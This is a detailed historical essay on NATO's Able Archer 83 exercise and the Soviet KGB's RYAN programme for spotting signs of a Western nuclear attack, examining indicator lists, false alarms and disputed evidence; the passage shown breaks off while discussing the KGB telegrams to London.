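# Able Archer 83 and the danger of over-reading warning indicators

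## What is a warning indicator, and what did the Soviet Union fear in 1983?

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters across western Europe practised the decisions and messages that would release nuclear weapons in a war with the Soviet Union. Since 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had run a programme called RYAN, in which officers abroad watched for specified signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. The exercise produced several of those signs. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, but the exercise ended on 11 November and no war followed. Historians still dispute how close the two sides came to war and how frightened the Soviet leaders were.

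### Indicators and the two kinds of error

An indicator is an observable event that intelligence analysts expect to occur if someone is preparing an action they fear. Analysts draw up an indicator list in advance and check incoming reports against it. The American analyst Cynthia Grabo distinguished indicators from "indications" in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a textbook she first wrote in the 1970s for classified use. An indication is news that an adversary has actually taken one of the expected steps. If analysts expect an enemy to call up reservists before attacking, the call-up is an indicator, and a report that reservists arrived at their barracks on Tuesday is an indication. Most people outside intelligence work use "indicator" for both.

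In Grabo's account, a warning is a hypothesis that "can be neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late", and the number of facts behind it matters less than how the analyst interprets them. James Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence, describes indicators only as signs that aggressive activity is growing more likely, and observes that policymakers would rather have a prediction of who will do what, where and when. Proctor (2024), in a study for the US National Intelligence University, found surprisingly little agreement among American intelligence agencies on how to define warning.

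A warning service can fail in two ways. A false positive, or false alarm, is a warning of a danger that does not exist. A false negative occurs when a danger is real but nobody warns of it, or nobody believes the warning. Disbelief was the problem Grabo knew best. Analysts using indicators had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed, but hardly anyone had listened.

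With the same evidence, an analyst can usually reduce missed attacks only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose an intelligence service watches for twenty signs and sounds the alarm when ten appear. An attacker that hides its preparations well may show only six, so the service lowers the threshold to five. It will then catch that attacker, but it will also sound the alarm for any large exercise or terrorist scare that produces five signs. Raising the threshold to fifteen would prevent those false alarms but miss the careful attacker. The service can reduce both errors if it finds signs that precede attacks and rarely occur otherwise.

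How much evidence should trigger a warning depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) gives roughly this advice. It is a review of American intelligence on the events of 1983 by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), and it stayed secret until 2015. The board wanted analysts to weigh both how likely each reading of an adversary's behaviour was to be right and how much damage would follow if they wrongly rejected it. A Soviet planner could apply the same rule to the United States and conclude that even a small chance of surprise attack deserved close attention. But the rule largely leaves out the harm of believing in a threat that isn't there. A false alarm does little harm if the response is to send more officers to watch, but if the response is to fire first, it starts the war that the list of indicators was meant to prevent.

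### Why Moscow feared a missed attack most

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons or leaders before they can be used. Preemption is striking first in the belief that the other side is about to attack. Soviet planning allowed for preemption. PFIAB found that Soviet military writers consistently held that the side that launched its massed nuclear strikes first would have the overwhelming advantage, and that in Soviet exercises a European war regularly turned nuclear when Soviet forces preempted an imminent NATO strike. A KGB cable of February 1983 stressed warning "at a very early stage", which suggested to the CIA historian Ben Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, that Moscow meant to hit American missiles before they could take off. This is his inference, and the cable's own phrase was "retaliatory measures".

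The German invasion of June 1941, Operation Barbarossa, influenced the planning. Fischer calls it the worst military disaster in Russian history. It was a false negative in which Stalin received detailed and timely warnings from many sources but did not believe them. One historian lists more than 80 warnings. Stalin assumed that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking and would not fight on two fronts at once. German deception contributed to his disbelief by presenting the build-up in the east as preparation for an invasion of Britain.

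Stalin also distrusted secret agents, whom an enemy could feed with lies, and wanted indirect signs that nobody could fake. His chief of military intelligence proposed watching the price of mutton in occupied Europe. A German army bound for a Russian winter would need sheepskin coats, the reasoning went, and the slaughter would flood the market with cheap meat. Hitler expected to win by autumn and made no winter preparations, so the sign would not have appeared however close the attack was. (Fischer takes the story from the Soviet defector Viktor Suvorov, whose books on 1941 many historians treat warily.)

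Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until his death in November 1982, and Yuri Andropov, the long-serving KGB chief who succeeded him, belonged to a generation whose political outlook was formed by the Second World War. For younger KGB officers the war was history, which may be why several of them privately discounted a threat that their superiors treated as urgent. When the Soviet ambassador in Washington asked Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, later chief of the General Staff, about military planning, Akhromeyev summed up the doctrine as "1941 shall not be repeated." Fischer suggests that because Stalin had erred by choosing the comfortable reading of his evidence, his successors may have decided to assume the worst, and built RYAN accordingly. He grants that officials could also invoke 1941 to manipulate one another, though this would only have worked on people who took the memory seriously.

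American policy gave the Soviet Union new grounds for its old fear. On 25 July 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, a secret order on the use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington, was the first to publish its nearly complete text. In the State Department's official edition, *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, Carter reaffirms deterrence as the fundamental aim and asks for retaliatory strikes that would work even after a Soviet attack without warning. He also asks for prepared options to strike Soviet military command posts and communications, and the "political control system", meaning in effect the leadership and its means of governing.

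Newspapers reported the gist within days, starting on 3 August 1980, and the National Security Archive notes that they correctly described the priority for military and leadership targets. According to PFIAB, by October an assessment written for the head of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, described the directive as readying American forces for a "sudden preemptive strike". The GRU had some reason to read it this way, because a force that can destroy command bunkers after absorbing an attack can also destroy them before one, and the weapons look the same in either case.

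The planned deployment of the Pershing II made this prospect more urgent. NATO had decided in 1979 to station the missile, an accurate American intermediate-range weapon, in West Germany to counter the Soviet SS-20s aimed at western Europe. The first were due in late 1983 and arrived after Able Archer had ended. The KGB's February cable put the Pershing II's flying time to distant targets in the Soviet Union at four to six minutes, compared with roughly twenty minutes in which to react to missiles from the United States. Fischer points out that Western estimates were the same, and that Soviet missiles could reach West Germany just as fast, which received little attention in Western debates.

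PFIAB calculated how much warning Moscow would have of a missile attack. New radars and satellites, complete by 1983, had raised it from about 13 minutes to about 30 for land-based missiles from the United States, and to a little over 15 for missiles from submarines. But the Soviets estimated only about 8 minutes for the Pershing II, less than Moscow had before years of expensive improvements. That estimate rested on a mistake, or perhaps on caution, because Warsaw Pact sources credited the missile with a range of 2,500 kilometres. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its planned sites.

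Eight minutes was frighteningly short for the Soviet command system. PFIAB judged that probably no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In most circumstances they would have at most ten minutes after confirming an attack to confer, agree and issue orders, very likely while hurrying to a bunker. If they failed to act, most of the arsenal would not be used. None of the long-range bombers stood on runway alert, and only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were normally on patrol or on their way to it. The missiles in silos could be launched within minutes, but they were fixed targets, so the order had to come before the enemy's warheads landed. The leaders who would have to give it were old and ill, and Andropov died in February 1984.

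### From 1981 to September 1983

Within weeks of Ronald Reagan's inauguration in January 1981, US forces began to probe the edges of Soviet territory. Bombers flew over the North Pole until Soviet radars switched on. Squadrons headed straight for Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment, sometimes several times in a week, then not at all for a while. According to Fischer, the probes were meant partly to find gaps in Soviet warning systems and partly to keep Moscow guessing. In August and September 1981, a fleet of 83 American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships entered the Norwegian Sea undetected by keeping radio silence and sending false radar signals. Four of the ships then spent nine days near the Kola Peninsula, a centre of Soviet naval power. In April 1983, carrier aircraft flew a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils, north of Japan. Fischer thinks the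 early probes may have prompted RYAN, though his evidence is mainly that RYAN began about three months after them.

The rhetoric also grew harsher. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and on March 23 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield American missiles with lasers on the ground and in space. Four days later Andropov accused the United States of preparing a first strike. He called the plan a "bid to disarm the Soviet Union". A shield can support such a charge because, even if it couldn't stop a full Soviet attack, it might stop the few missiles that survived an American one. Fischer believes that the Soviet alarm was genuine, but he describes these years as essentially a war of words, with no confrontation that was likely to grow into a nuclear war.

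On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed over the Kamchatka Peninsula and Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet air defence forces in the region had been on edge since the mock bombing run in April, after which Moscow reprimanded, moved or dismissed some senior officers. Soviet commanders said they had taken the airliner for an American reconnaissance plane of a type that often flew a similar route. By the next day analysts at the CIA and the National Security Agency had concluded that the Soviets probably did not know it was a civilian aircraft.

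Washington still publicly called it deliberate mass murder, and never withdrew the charge. Moscow took the campaign that followed as proof that American intelligence had staged the whole affair. The Defence Ministry and the KGB said the same in a secret memorandum to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, so the claim was not just propaganda. Each government chose the most hostile explanation of a real event. On 29 September Andropov declared that recent events had "completely" dispelled any illusion that American policy might improve. Fischer judges that the affair ended any remaining debate among Soviet leaders about American intentions.

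### The satellite alarm of 26 September

Three days before that declaration, just after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computers reported one missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov judged the warning false, mainly because a real American attack would have come as a barrage large enough to cripple the country, according to Physics Today. He also doubted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar, which would have picked up incoming missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*, he reported a false alarm to his superiors and was later reprimanded for gaps in his logbook. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that a satellite had registered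 sunlight on the tops of clouds as a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

Petrov's alarm and the alarm over Able Archer came six weeks apart but involved different errors. In September a faulty sensor reported missiles that did not exist, and radar, an independent instrument, exposed the mistake. RYAN relied largely on true observations. American squadrons had flown at the Soviet border, the Pershings were on their way, and in November NATO headquarters would practise the release of nuclear weapons. A second officer sent to check any of this would have reported the same thing. The error was in inferring what the Americans intended from what they were doing, and radar could not test that inference. Petrov had disbelieved his alarm mainly because five missiles did not fit his idea of a real attack. Asking what a real attack would look like would have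 been useful for RYAN too, because it did not depend on any instrument.

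## How did the Soviet RYAN programme look for signs of attack?

RYAN stands for *raketno-yadernoe napadenie*, Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The name covered both the watch KGB officers kept abroad and a computer model that calculated whether the Soviet Union had grown weak enough to invite an attack. The name often appears as VRYAN in American documents, with the V standing for "surprise".

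### From Andropov's speech to the February telegram

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the new priority in a secret speech to its officers on 25 March 1981. He told them that the objective of foreign intelligence was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", above all preparations for a nuclear strike. He repeated the instruction on 25 May at a KGB conference that Leonid Brezhnev attended, adding that a general picture was no longer enough and that he wanted "concrete information about all important details". The National Security Archive (2018) published both texts from the Ukrainian KGB archives. Historians had previously known the May speech through Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. The text confirms the instruction he reported, but it does not contain the name RYAN or mention joint work with military intelligence, both of which were in his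 account.

The conference covered more than nuclear attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, cites an East German record in which a KGB officer sums up the new line as "allow no surprises" and applies it to terrorism, the economy, morale and the construction industry.

According to PFIAB, Andropov set up a special institute and gave it only until November 1981 to prepare the first requirements for stations abroad. The institute asked for more time and did not get it, and some officers in the field blamed the haste for badly conceived requirements. In May 1982 the heads of the Warsaw Pact's foreign intelligence services met in Moscow and drew up recommendations for joint work on early warning. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, thinks RYAN may not have officially begun until then.

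A telegram sent to the KGB's London station on 17 February 1983 gives the clearest account of what KGB stations had to do. Headquarters set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to watch the people who would take nuclear decisions for Western governments, their lines of communication, the places where they would take those decisions, nuclear weapons stores, military bases and the security services. They were also to find out where ministers would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held, and what the heads of churches and banks were doing. Some tasks had deadlines in June or September 1983. Headquarters wanted reports at least every two weeks on two others, which concerned the government and counter-intelligence bodies that would be involved in a nuclear war.

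Headquarters expected an attack to follow a decision "in the shortest possible time", with great secrecy and under the guise of manoeuvres or training. Yet an attached description of Western procedures assumed that NATO would still need a substantial period of preparation. RYAN depended on that assumption, because an officer in London could not have detected an attack that needed no preparation. Soviet military thinking was moving away from it. PFIAB cites an American estimate of a classified Soviet discussion in the mid-1980s, according to which the crisis before a war might last only a few hours, rather than the several days to months expected earlier. An officer who reported once a fortnight could easily have missed preparations that took hours.

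The National Security Archive judges many of the assigned observations to be very poor indicators of an attack, but thinks that watching communications, decision-makers and especially missile depots might have worked. The telegram comes from Gordievsky, who published it in 1991 with the historian Christopher Andrew. They reproduced only the first page in the original Russian and printed the rest in English translation, as the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, pointed out in 2014. KGB annual reports and files from Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria support the general account, but don't authenticate every line.

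### The catalogue of 1984

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) is a much longer list. It survives because the KGB gave it to the Stasi, the East German Ministry for State Security. A general in the Stasi's foreign intelligence service forwarded a copy to a colleague on 27 August 1984. The list covers five areas, each broken down from broad tasks into "main measures" and then into "special indicators" that an observer could check.

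The numbering links each special indicator to a main measure, and each measure to a task. In the political area, for example, the third task is to notice when the United States consults its allies about a nuclear attack. One main measure under that task is the activation of NATO's machinery for "nuclear consultations". This measure has ten special indicators, such as extra staff in the alliance's situation room, or an announcement by the Secretary General of alert condition "Bravo" or "Charlie" for NATO headquarters.

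| Area | Tasks | Main measures | Special indicators | Special indicators possible in peacetime |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Political | 5 | 16 | 53 | 47 |
| Military | 3 | 10 | 60 | 53 |
| Intelligence services | 2 | 10 | 47 | 44 |
| Civil defence | 5 | 12 | 23 | 20 |
| Economic | 3 | 9 | 14 | 8 |
| Total | 18 | 57 | 197 | 172 |

The last column includes every special indicator except those that name a decision or request to attack, the readying or issue of live nuclear weapons, an actual evacuation, or a measure that puts a country on a war footing, such as press censorship. It leaves out tasks and main measures because they mostly describe the same events in broader terms. About 172 of the 197 special indicators, or 87 per cent, could therefore occur when nobody was planning a war. A few cases are debatable, and a stricter count might also exclude hospitals that discharge as many patients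 as they can, but no reasonable rule would change the proportion much. The economic area has the smallest share of these ambiguous indicators because so many of its entries are drastic, like the requisition of merchant ships or the removal of factory equipment from border areas.

The indicators differ greatly in strength, because an event that can happen in peacetime may still be rare enough to be informative. Among the weakest are "parking of a large number of vehicles used by official people" at the White House, cancelled dinner engagements, the arrival of former presidents in Washington, and "simultaneous unexpected leaves from receptions, dinners, balls, and business meetings". Any serious political crisis could produce these, and a state funeral would also bring former presidents to Washington. A change of alert condition at NATO headquarters is stronger evidence because the alliance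 has to decide on it, but NATO might also change it in a crisis because it feared a Soviet attack.

The strongest entry is the "forwarding of the order to the troops to launch missiles". It appears under both the political and the military area, but with no special indicators in either. It would also have come too late to help much, because Soviet planners expected about eight minutes' warning of a Pershing II. News that American crews were taking nuclear bombs out of storage and loading them on to aircraft outside the normal alert force would have been more useful. It would have been hard to explain innocently and might have come hours earlier.

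Some entries are oddly precise. The compilers gave the street address of the American emergency management agency and named the underground shelter in New Jersey where they expected part of the telephone company AT&T to move. They wanted to know if museums closed, "maybe under the pretext of repair work", and if Western countries slaughtered livestock in large numbers and stored the meat, which recalls the mutton prices of 1941. Four of the military signs appear twice, once for American forces and once for NATO armies: tighter security at bases, preparations to hand out ammunition and food, bans on leave, and the issue of protective gear.

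The compilers noticed that exercises made the signs harder to interpret, but they did not solve the problem. In two entries they discounted odd working hours in military staffs and unusually frequent intelligence summaries when these were part of NATO's large command exercises. In another they told observers to look for troops who stayed in garrisons or training areas "under the pretext to conduct exercises". They also listed "extensive exercises" by American strategic forces as a main measure in its own right. An analyst could therefore cite the same exercise both as the innocent explanation of one sign and as a sign itself.

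The compilers also did not say how to combine the entries. Schaefer and colleagues found no ranking or numerical weights in the Soviet and East German documents, and no stated number of signs that would amount to a warning. Jones, who wrote part of their commentary, still thinks the full catalogue makes RYAN look more rational than Gordievsky's shorter list had suggested. That is fair as far as coverage goes, because an American president could hardly have prepared for nuclear war without setting off many of the entries. But a thorough list can still give no help in distinguishing preparations for an attack from some other crisis in Washington.

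Historians usually give the number of indicators as 292, but they disagree about when the list was ready. Miles dates the final version to 1986, whereas Schaefer and colleagues give 292 as the total for the KGB's 1984 catalogue in one place and for a May 1986 catalogue in another. The English translation of the 1984 text has only 272 numbered entries across all three levels. At least one entry seems to be missing, because the economic area has a special indicator 2.1.1 but no main measure 2.1.

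The figure of 292 indicators comes from a Stasi progress report, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* dates to 6 May 1986. The Stasi said in the report that it could cover 226 of them, at least to some degree. Fischer takes the 292 to be the entries in East Germany's own catalogue, which the Stasi had agreed to bring into line with the KGB's. Most likely, a full KGB catalogue existed by August 1984, and 292 was the size of a later or an East German version. The 1986 date therefore doesn't show that the KGB lacked a usable list until then.

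### Three hundred posts

In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, spent five days in East Berlin explaining RYAN to the Stasi. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, recorded what he said in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984). The note is the best source on how the KGB organised the work.

The KGB had earmarked 300 posts for RYAN and reserved 50 of them for a new division, founded that July inside the information department of its foreign intelligence directorate. The head of the division would also be secretary of a special commission under the KGB's chairman, Viktor Chebrikov. Shapkin described four planned sections. The first would have about 15 posts and keep watch around the clock, with two people on each shift. The second would follow the indicators and keep the list up to date. The third would judge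 whether events amounted to a crisis, and the fourth would coordinate the work with other KGB units. Shapkin called the plan tentative because the KGB was still considering it.

Residents, the heads of KGB stations abroad, had to report on RYAN every month, and immediately in urgent cases. Their reports went straight to the head of foreign intelligence, with a copy to the department that supervised the resident. Instead of the full catalogue, headquarters sent residents about five pages of explanation and one or two tasks derived from it for each of the five areas. It withheld the catalogue for secrecy and to avoid "boilerplate language", since an officer who had the whole list could have simply ticked off entries and repeated Moscow's own phrases.

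Shapkin recommended the list only as a second-best method. The KGB most wanted to obtain Western documents that showed a decision to attack, and meant to use indicators where it could not get them. He also warned against being deceived by the number of Western measures and of indicators that pointed to them. He explained that about a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a surprise attack would not need every preparation on the list. He said the KGB should try to include only signs that were "indispensable" for an attack.

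This rule protects against a missed attack better than against a false alarm. If a step is indispensable and a reliable observer reports that it has not happened, no attack is coming yet. If it has happened, the observer still needs to know how often it happens in peacetime. A president would probably have to confer with senior advisers before ordering a nuclear strike, but presidents do that all the time. Wolf's note includes no test for how rare a sign is in peacetime, only a general demand for constant assessment of whether developments "actually constitute a crisis or not".

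### A score for Soviet strength

The KGB used the computer model to try to measure how vulnerable the Soviet Union had become, regardless of what Western governments were doing at the time. According to PFIAB, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979. Fischer mentions an estimate that KGB foreign intelligence prepared in early 1981 using a computer program that was several years old. That program may well have been the same model.

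The model's database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed in new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, raw materials and currency reserves. The program fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale:

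Soviet score = 100 × (Soviet power ÷ American power)

The KGB's experts considered the country safe from an American first strike at a score of 60, though they preferred a margin up to 70, and they treated 40 as the critical level. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Because the score was a ratio, it could fall even while the Soviet economy and armed forces were growing, if the American ones grew faster.

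If the score dropped below 40, the KGB and the military were to inform the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. PFIAB also relays a claim, with its source redacted, that the Soviet Union would attack preemptively within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. The board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans around its results. The Politburo reportedly received the model's results once a month, but the board could not tell how much influence they had.

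A score of 45 was not evidence that anyone was preparing an attack. The KGB's analysts had assumed that the United States might strike once it was decisively superior, and the model measured only how close it was to that superiority. They had some reason to doubt this assumption, since the United States had been the only nuclear power until 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union. The choice of factors was also doubtful, because labour and raw materials matter greatly in a four-year war, but the success of a nuclear first strike depends on how many of the victim's weapons survive.

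On that narrower question, the Soviet Union had reason to worry. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. But that is still about 1,500 warheads, more than enough to make an attack disastrous for the United States.

PFIAB suspected that a numerical model would have appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. A 1988 American intelligence estimate called the available reporting on RYAN "reliable", though incomplete, and said that the model's results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

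It is uncertain whether the model drew on reports from officers abroad. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) write in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* that its data included indicators reported by agents, but the board said that it did not know the individual data elements. If agents' reports did go in, a full car park in Washington could have lowered the Soviet score. If they did not, the score and the reports were separate reasons for alarm, and KGB analysts could easily have mistaken each for confirmation of the other.

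### Was RYAN working in autumn 1983?

In 1983 most of this organisation lay in the future, and Miles argues that RYAN was then "little more than a fledgling research and development project". The KGB housed it in a research institute instead of an operational department, and until early 1985 officials usually spoke of the RYAN "problem", something to be studied and solved. In February 1983 the head of the Stasi, Erich Mielke, complained that the proposed criteria were too narrow. About a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". His institute had by then filled seven binders with possible indicators. (The Wilson Center Digital Archive dates the record of this talk to 7 November, the day Able Archer began, but that is when a Stasi general forwarded it.)

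Miles also describes RYAN as an attempt to build a computer system that could analyse many kinds of intelligence at once, and he is probably right that it was far from ready. As late as 1986, Warsaw Pact intelligence officials thought the technology needed significant improvement. This system was presumably different from the strength model that PFIAB described, which compared national power and did not need live reports. Miles also cites East German scepticism about computers in intelligence work, and Jones and colleagues similarly see a snide remark by Wolf about Soviet computing. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in Wolf's note the warning comes from Shapkin, who had just seen the Stasi's own computer applications. Shapkin advised his hosts to start from a realistic design because, in Soviet experience, such projects risked never being carried out.

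The case that RYAN extended beyond a research institute rests mainly on orders that KGB stations already had. From February 1983, the London residency had a list of tasks with deadlines that fell before Able Archer, and it had to report every fortnight. The KGB had sent instructions to its officers in the United States even earlier. According to PFIAB, the KGB demanded so much of the residency there that it had to create a large RYAN unit. The FBI did not discover the unit, but from 1982 it noticed that Soviet intelligence was making a greater effort to collect American military plans. In 1983 and 1984 it also saw Czechoslovak intelligence searching aggressively for warning data.

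Much of the argument for a late start depends on the East German files, but these may also make the programme look younger than it was, because they record what Moscow told an ally that joined late. Schaefer and colleagues date systematic Stasi collection to an order of February 1985, at least two years after KGB stations in the West had received theirs. They also quote Chebrikov telling Mielke on 9 February 1983 that the work was "definitely not finalized", though the KGB sent its telegram to London eight days later.

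By autumn 1983 the KGB was collecting information, at least in Washington and London, but it had no finished method for evaluating it. It lacked the round-the-clock division and probably an agreed catalogue. Miles therefore argues persuasively that Soviet leaders would not have launched a nuclear strike on the basis of RYAN alone, but he is less persuasive in treating the missing parts as proof that RYAN could have had little influence on them. Officers could still send worrying reports to Moscow, where nobody yet had the job of assessing day and night whether the signs added up to a crisis. Historians would need the RYAN reports of November 1983 to settle how much that mattered, and none has become available. Jones suggests that the KGB may have founded the new division in response to false warnings during Able Archer, but Wolf's note does not mention the exercise.

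The KGB kept expanding RYAN after the tension of 1983 eased, and monthly reports survive up to April 1989. In 1986 the Stasi admitted that it still had not achieved the main goal of learning in advance of an American decision to launch. The KGB ended the programme in late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union dissolved. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, called it "an atavism of the Cold War". By his account, it had been reduced to regular reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

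## What happened in the Able Archer exercise, and which indicators did it match?

NATO held Able Archer every autumn to practise the change from conventional to nuclear war. It was a command-post exercise, in which staff officers at their wartime headquarters responded to invented news of a war by sending one another the requests and orders a real war would require. The troops they commanded on paper stayed in barracks.

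The main participants in 1983 were Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), in Belgium, and the levels of command below it. Air Chief Marshal Sir Peter Terry, the British deputy commander, played the Supreme Allied Commander. Small "response cells" in the Pentagon and the British Ministry of Defence stood in for their governments, and the exercise's directing staff stood in for NATO. SHAPE's chief historian, Gregory Pedlow, supplied these details in a summary based on files that are still secret. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) includes the summary alongside American Air Force records.

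### The last part of Autumn Forge

Able Archer came at the end of Autumn Forge, a series of at least six exercises that lasted for months and used real soldiers. The largest was Reforger, short for "return of forces to Germany", in which the United States practised reinforcing Europe for a conventional war. About 40,000 American, Dutch, German, British and Canadian troops took part. According to figures the US Air Force gave Congress, Reforger cost more than twenty times as much as Able Archer.

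The Air Force recorded 172 missions for Autumn Forge as a whole, carrying 19,000 American soldiers and 1,500 tons of cargo across the Atlantic. Reforger accounted for 16,044 of those soldiers, though writers often attribute all 19,000, and 170 flights, to Reforger alone. The transport aircraft kept radio silence during the crossings, which took eight days in all. Deployments to Europe lasted until 15 November, so more American troops than usual were on the continent while staff officers simulated a nuclear war in Able Archer.

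The Air Force called Able Archer the "culmination" of both Reforger and Autumn Forge, a connection that SHAPE's summary leaves out. Soviet analysts seem to have seen it similarly. According to Jones, they used the name Autumn Forge 83 for the whole series, and "Able Archer 83" became the usual name only after a British newspaper article in October 1988. So a Soviet officer who later said he had never heard of Able Archer might still have followed the exercise closely.

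### Five days of an invented war

In the script, a change of leadership in "Orange", a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact, leads to a quarrel over gains that "Blue", or NATO, has made in the Persian Gulf. Orange invades Yugoslavia, Finland and eventually Norway. On 4 November it attacks along NATO's whole European front, and Blue declares a general alert. On 6 November Orange begins to use chemical weapons. All of this was background for the players to read before the exercise began.

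The exercise began on Monday 7 November, a public holiday in the Soviet Union for the anniversary of the Revolution. Orange was advancing and had more troops on the way, so early that day the Supreme Commander asked for political guidance on nuclear weapons. On the morning of 8 November he requested a limited first use against fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. The cells playing the political authorities approved it that evening, and Blue fired the weapons, on paper, the next morning. Orange did not stop, so late on 9 November the commander asked to use more, and he received approval on the afternoon of the 10th. Blue fired again, also on paper, on the morning of 11 November, and the exercise ended on schedule.

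Many accounts say the exercise began on 2 November. The State Department's document collection *Foreign Relations 1981–1988 Volume IV* gives that date, as do a British report of March 1984 that it quotes and Oleg Gordievsky. But American officers who took part recorded the dates as 7 to 11 November in a report they wrote three weeks afterwards, and Pedlow confirms those dates. Jones made the same correction in a letter to the journal *Survival*, posted as *War Scare* on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted. The earlier date may come from preparatory messages that NATO sent before the 7th. Other accounts give 4 November, the day Orange attacks in the exercise's script.

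The correct start date matters for judging the Soviet response. Some Soviet air units went on alert several days before the exercise began on 7 November, so they were preparing for an exercise they expected. If it had started on 2 November, they would have been reacting to one already under way.

### What was new in 1983

According to the British report, NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats for moving to nuclear war, and it put more emphasis on messages from headquarters to the commands below them. The exercise also started differently. In earlier years it had begun with NATO's forces already at General Alert, but in 1983 the preparatory messages took them there from normal readiness, one alert phase at a time. These alerts were simulated, and no real unit changed its readiness. But an eavesdropper who did not know that the messages belonged to an exercise, or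 did not believe it, would have seen what looked like NATO moving to a war footing.

The exercise also had a newly developed conventional phase, so the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American heavy bombers, sent nine officers to advise on the use of B-52s. In NATO usage a "strike" was a nuclear attack, but players repeatedly called the bombers' sorties "strikes" when they did not mean that. The officers reported the slips as part of a "sensitive, political issue". They said that colleagues had quickly corrected the word "in most cases", but they worried about what an outsider might infer from it, though their worry is not evidence that anyone outside was listening.

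Orange's chemical attacks gave the players a reason to practise moving from their permanent war headquarters to an alternate one. The American officers went to a barracks in West Germany, where they wore helmets, gas masks and chemical suits. The National Security Archive (2015) counts this move and the Reforger airlift among the "significant new provocative features" of 1983. That description is doubtful for the airlift, since this was the fifteenth Reforger. Pedlow mentions the change of headquarters only as one of the things NATO practised.

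The evidence for dummy warheads is weaker. PFIAB wrote that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic-looking ones. The Journal, an Irish news site, quotes the full sentence, which begins "We are told that", so the board was repeating what it had been told. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) says the dummy weapons "fooled Soviet spies", though nothing in PFIAB's sentence suggests that any spy saw them. PFIAB's claim is also hard to reconcile with the British report, which described Able Archer as "entirely a Command Post Exercise". The aircraft crews may have been doing a separate drill at the same time.

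The exercise was milder than usual in one respect, because the Supreme Commander had decided beforehand to reduce the nuclear exchange between Blue and Orange. According to SHAPE, the scenario began at a low level of crisis, so there was less nuclear play than in previous years.

### Which leaders were supposed to take part?

No national leader took part in Able Archer 83, and historians disagree about whether any had been meant to. Robert McFarlane, then Reagan's national security adviser, said about six years later that he had thought an exercise "with principals in place" could alarm Moscow. By his account, he and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, agreed that some players should be conspicuously missing, notably the president, the vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Weinberger did not remember this. Pedlow maintains that NATO never planned to involve national leaders.

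The World gives the president a role in the original scenario, much like McFarlane's version. Some popular accounts go further and say that Margaret Thatcher and Helmut Kohl, the British and West German leaders, actually took part, which Pedlow's statement contradicts. The documents Jones obtained mention only a "small" Joint Chiefs cell in Washington.

NATO had held another exercise that went through the steps to general war in March 1983. In Wintex-Cimex 83, a war game on a similar scale to Autumn Forge, the players simulated full mobilisation, approved requests to use nuclear weapons and climbed to DEFCON 1, the highest American alert level. McFarlane misremembered when he called such exercises "very rare" and said he could not recall another since the 1960s.

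Wintex also provides some support for McFarlane's account. At a review afterwards, held partly with the autumn exercise in mind, the defence secretary's representatives asked for more senior players in Washington. Somebody may well have provisionally included the president and the chiefs in the November exercise, and McFarlane may have had them removed before SHAPE's planners heard of it. That would make both his account and Pedlow's honest, but no document has yet confirmed this.

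### The exercise against the KGB's lists

Two KGB telegrams to London show what Soviet intelligence officers were looking for in 1983. The February telegram set out their standing tasks. The second, dated 5 November, answered a request from London for information on how the United States and its allies might prepare an attack from British territory. Moscow told the officers to watch for contacts between American and British leaders, with 13 Ministry of Defence buildings among the places to observe, and for alerts at bases and new channels of communication. (Gordievsky published the November telegram only in English, so nobody can check it against a Russian original.)

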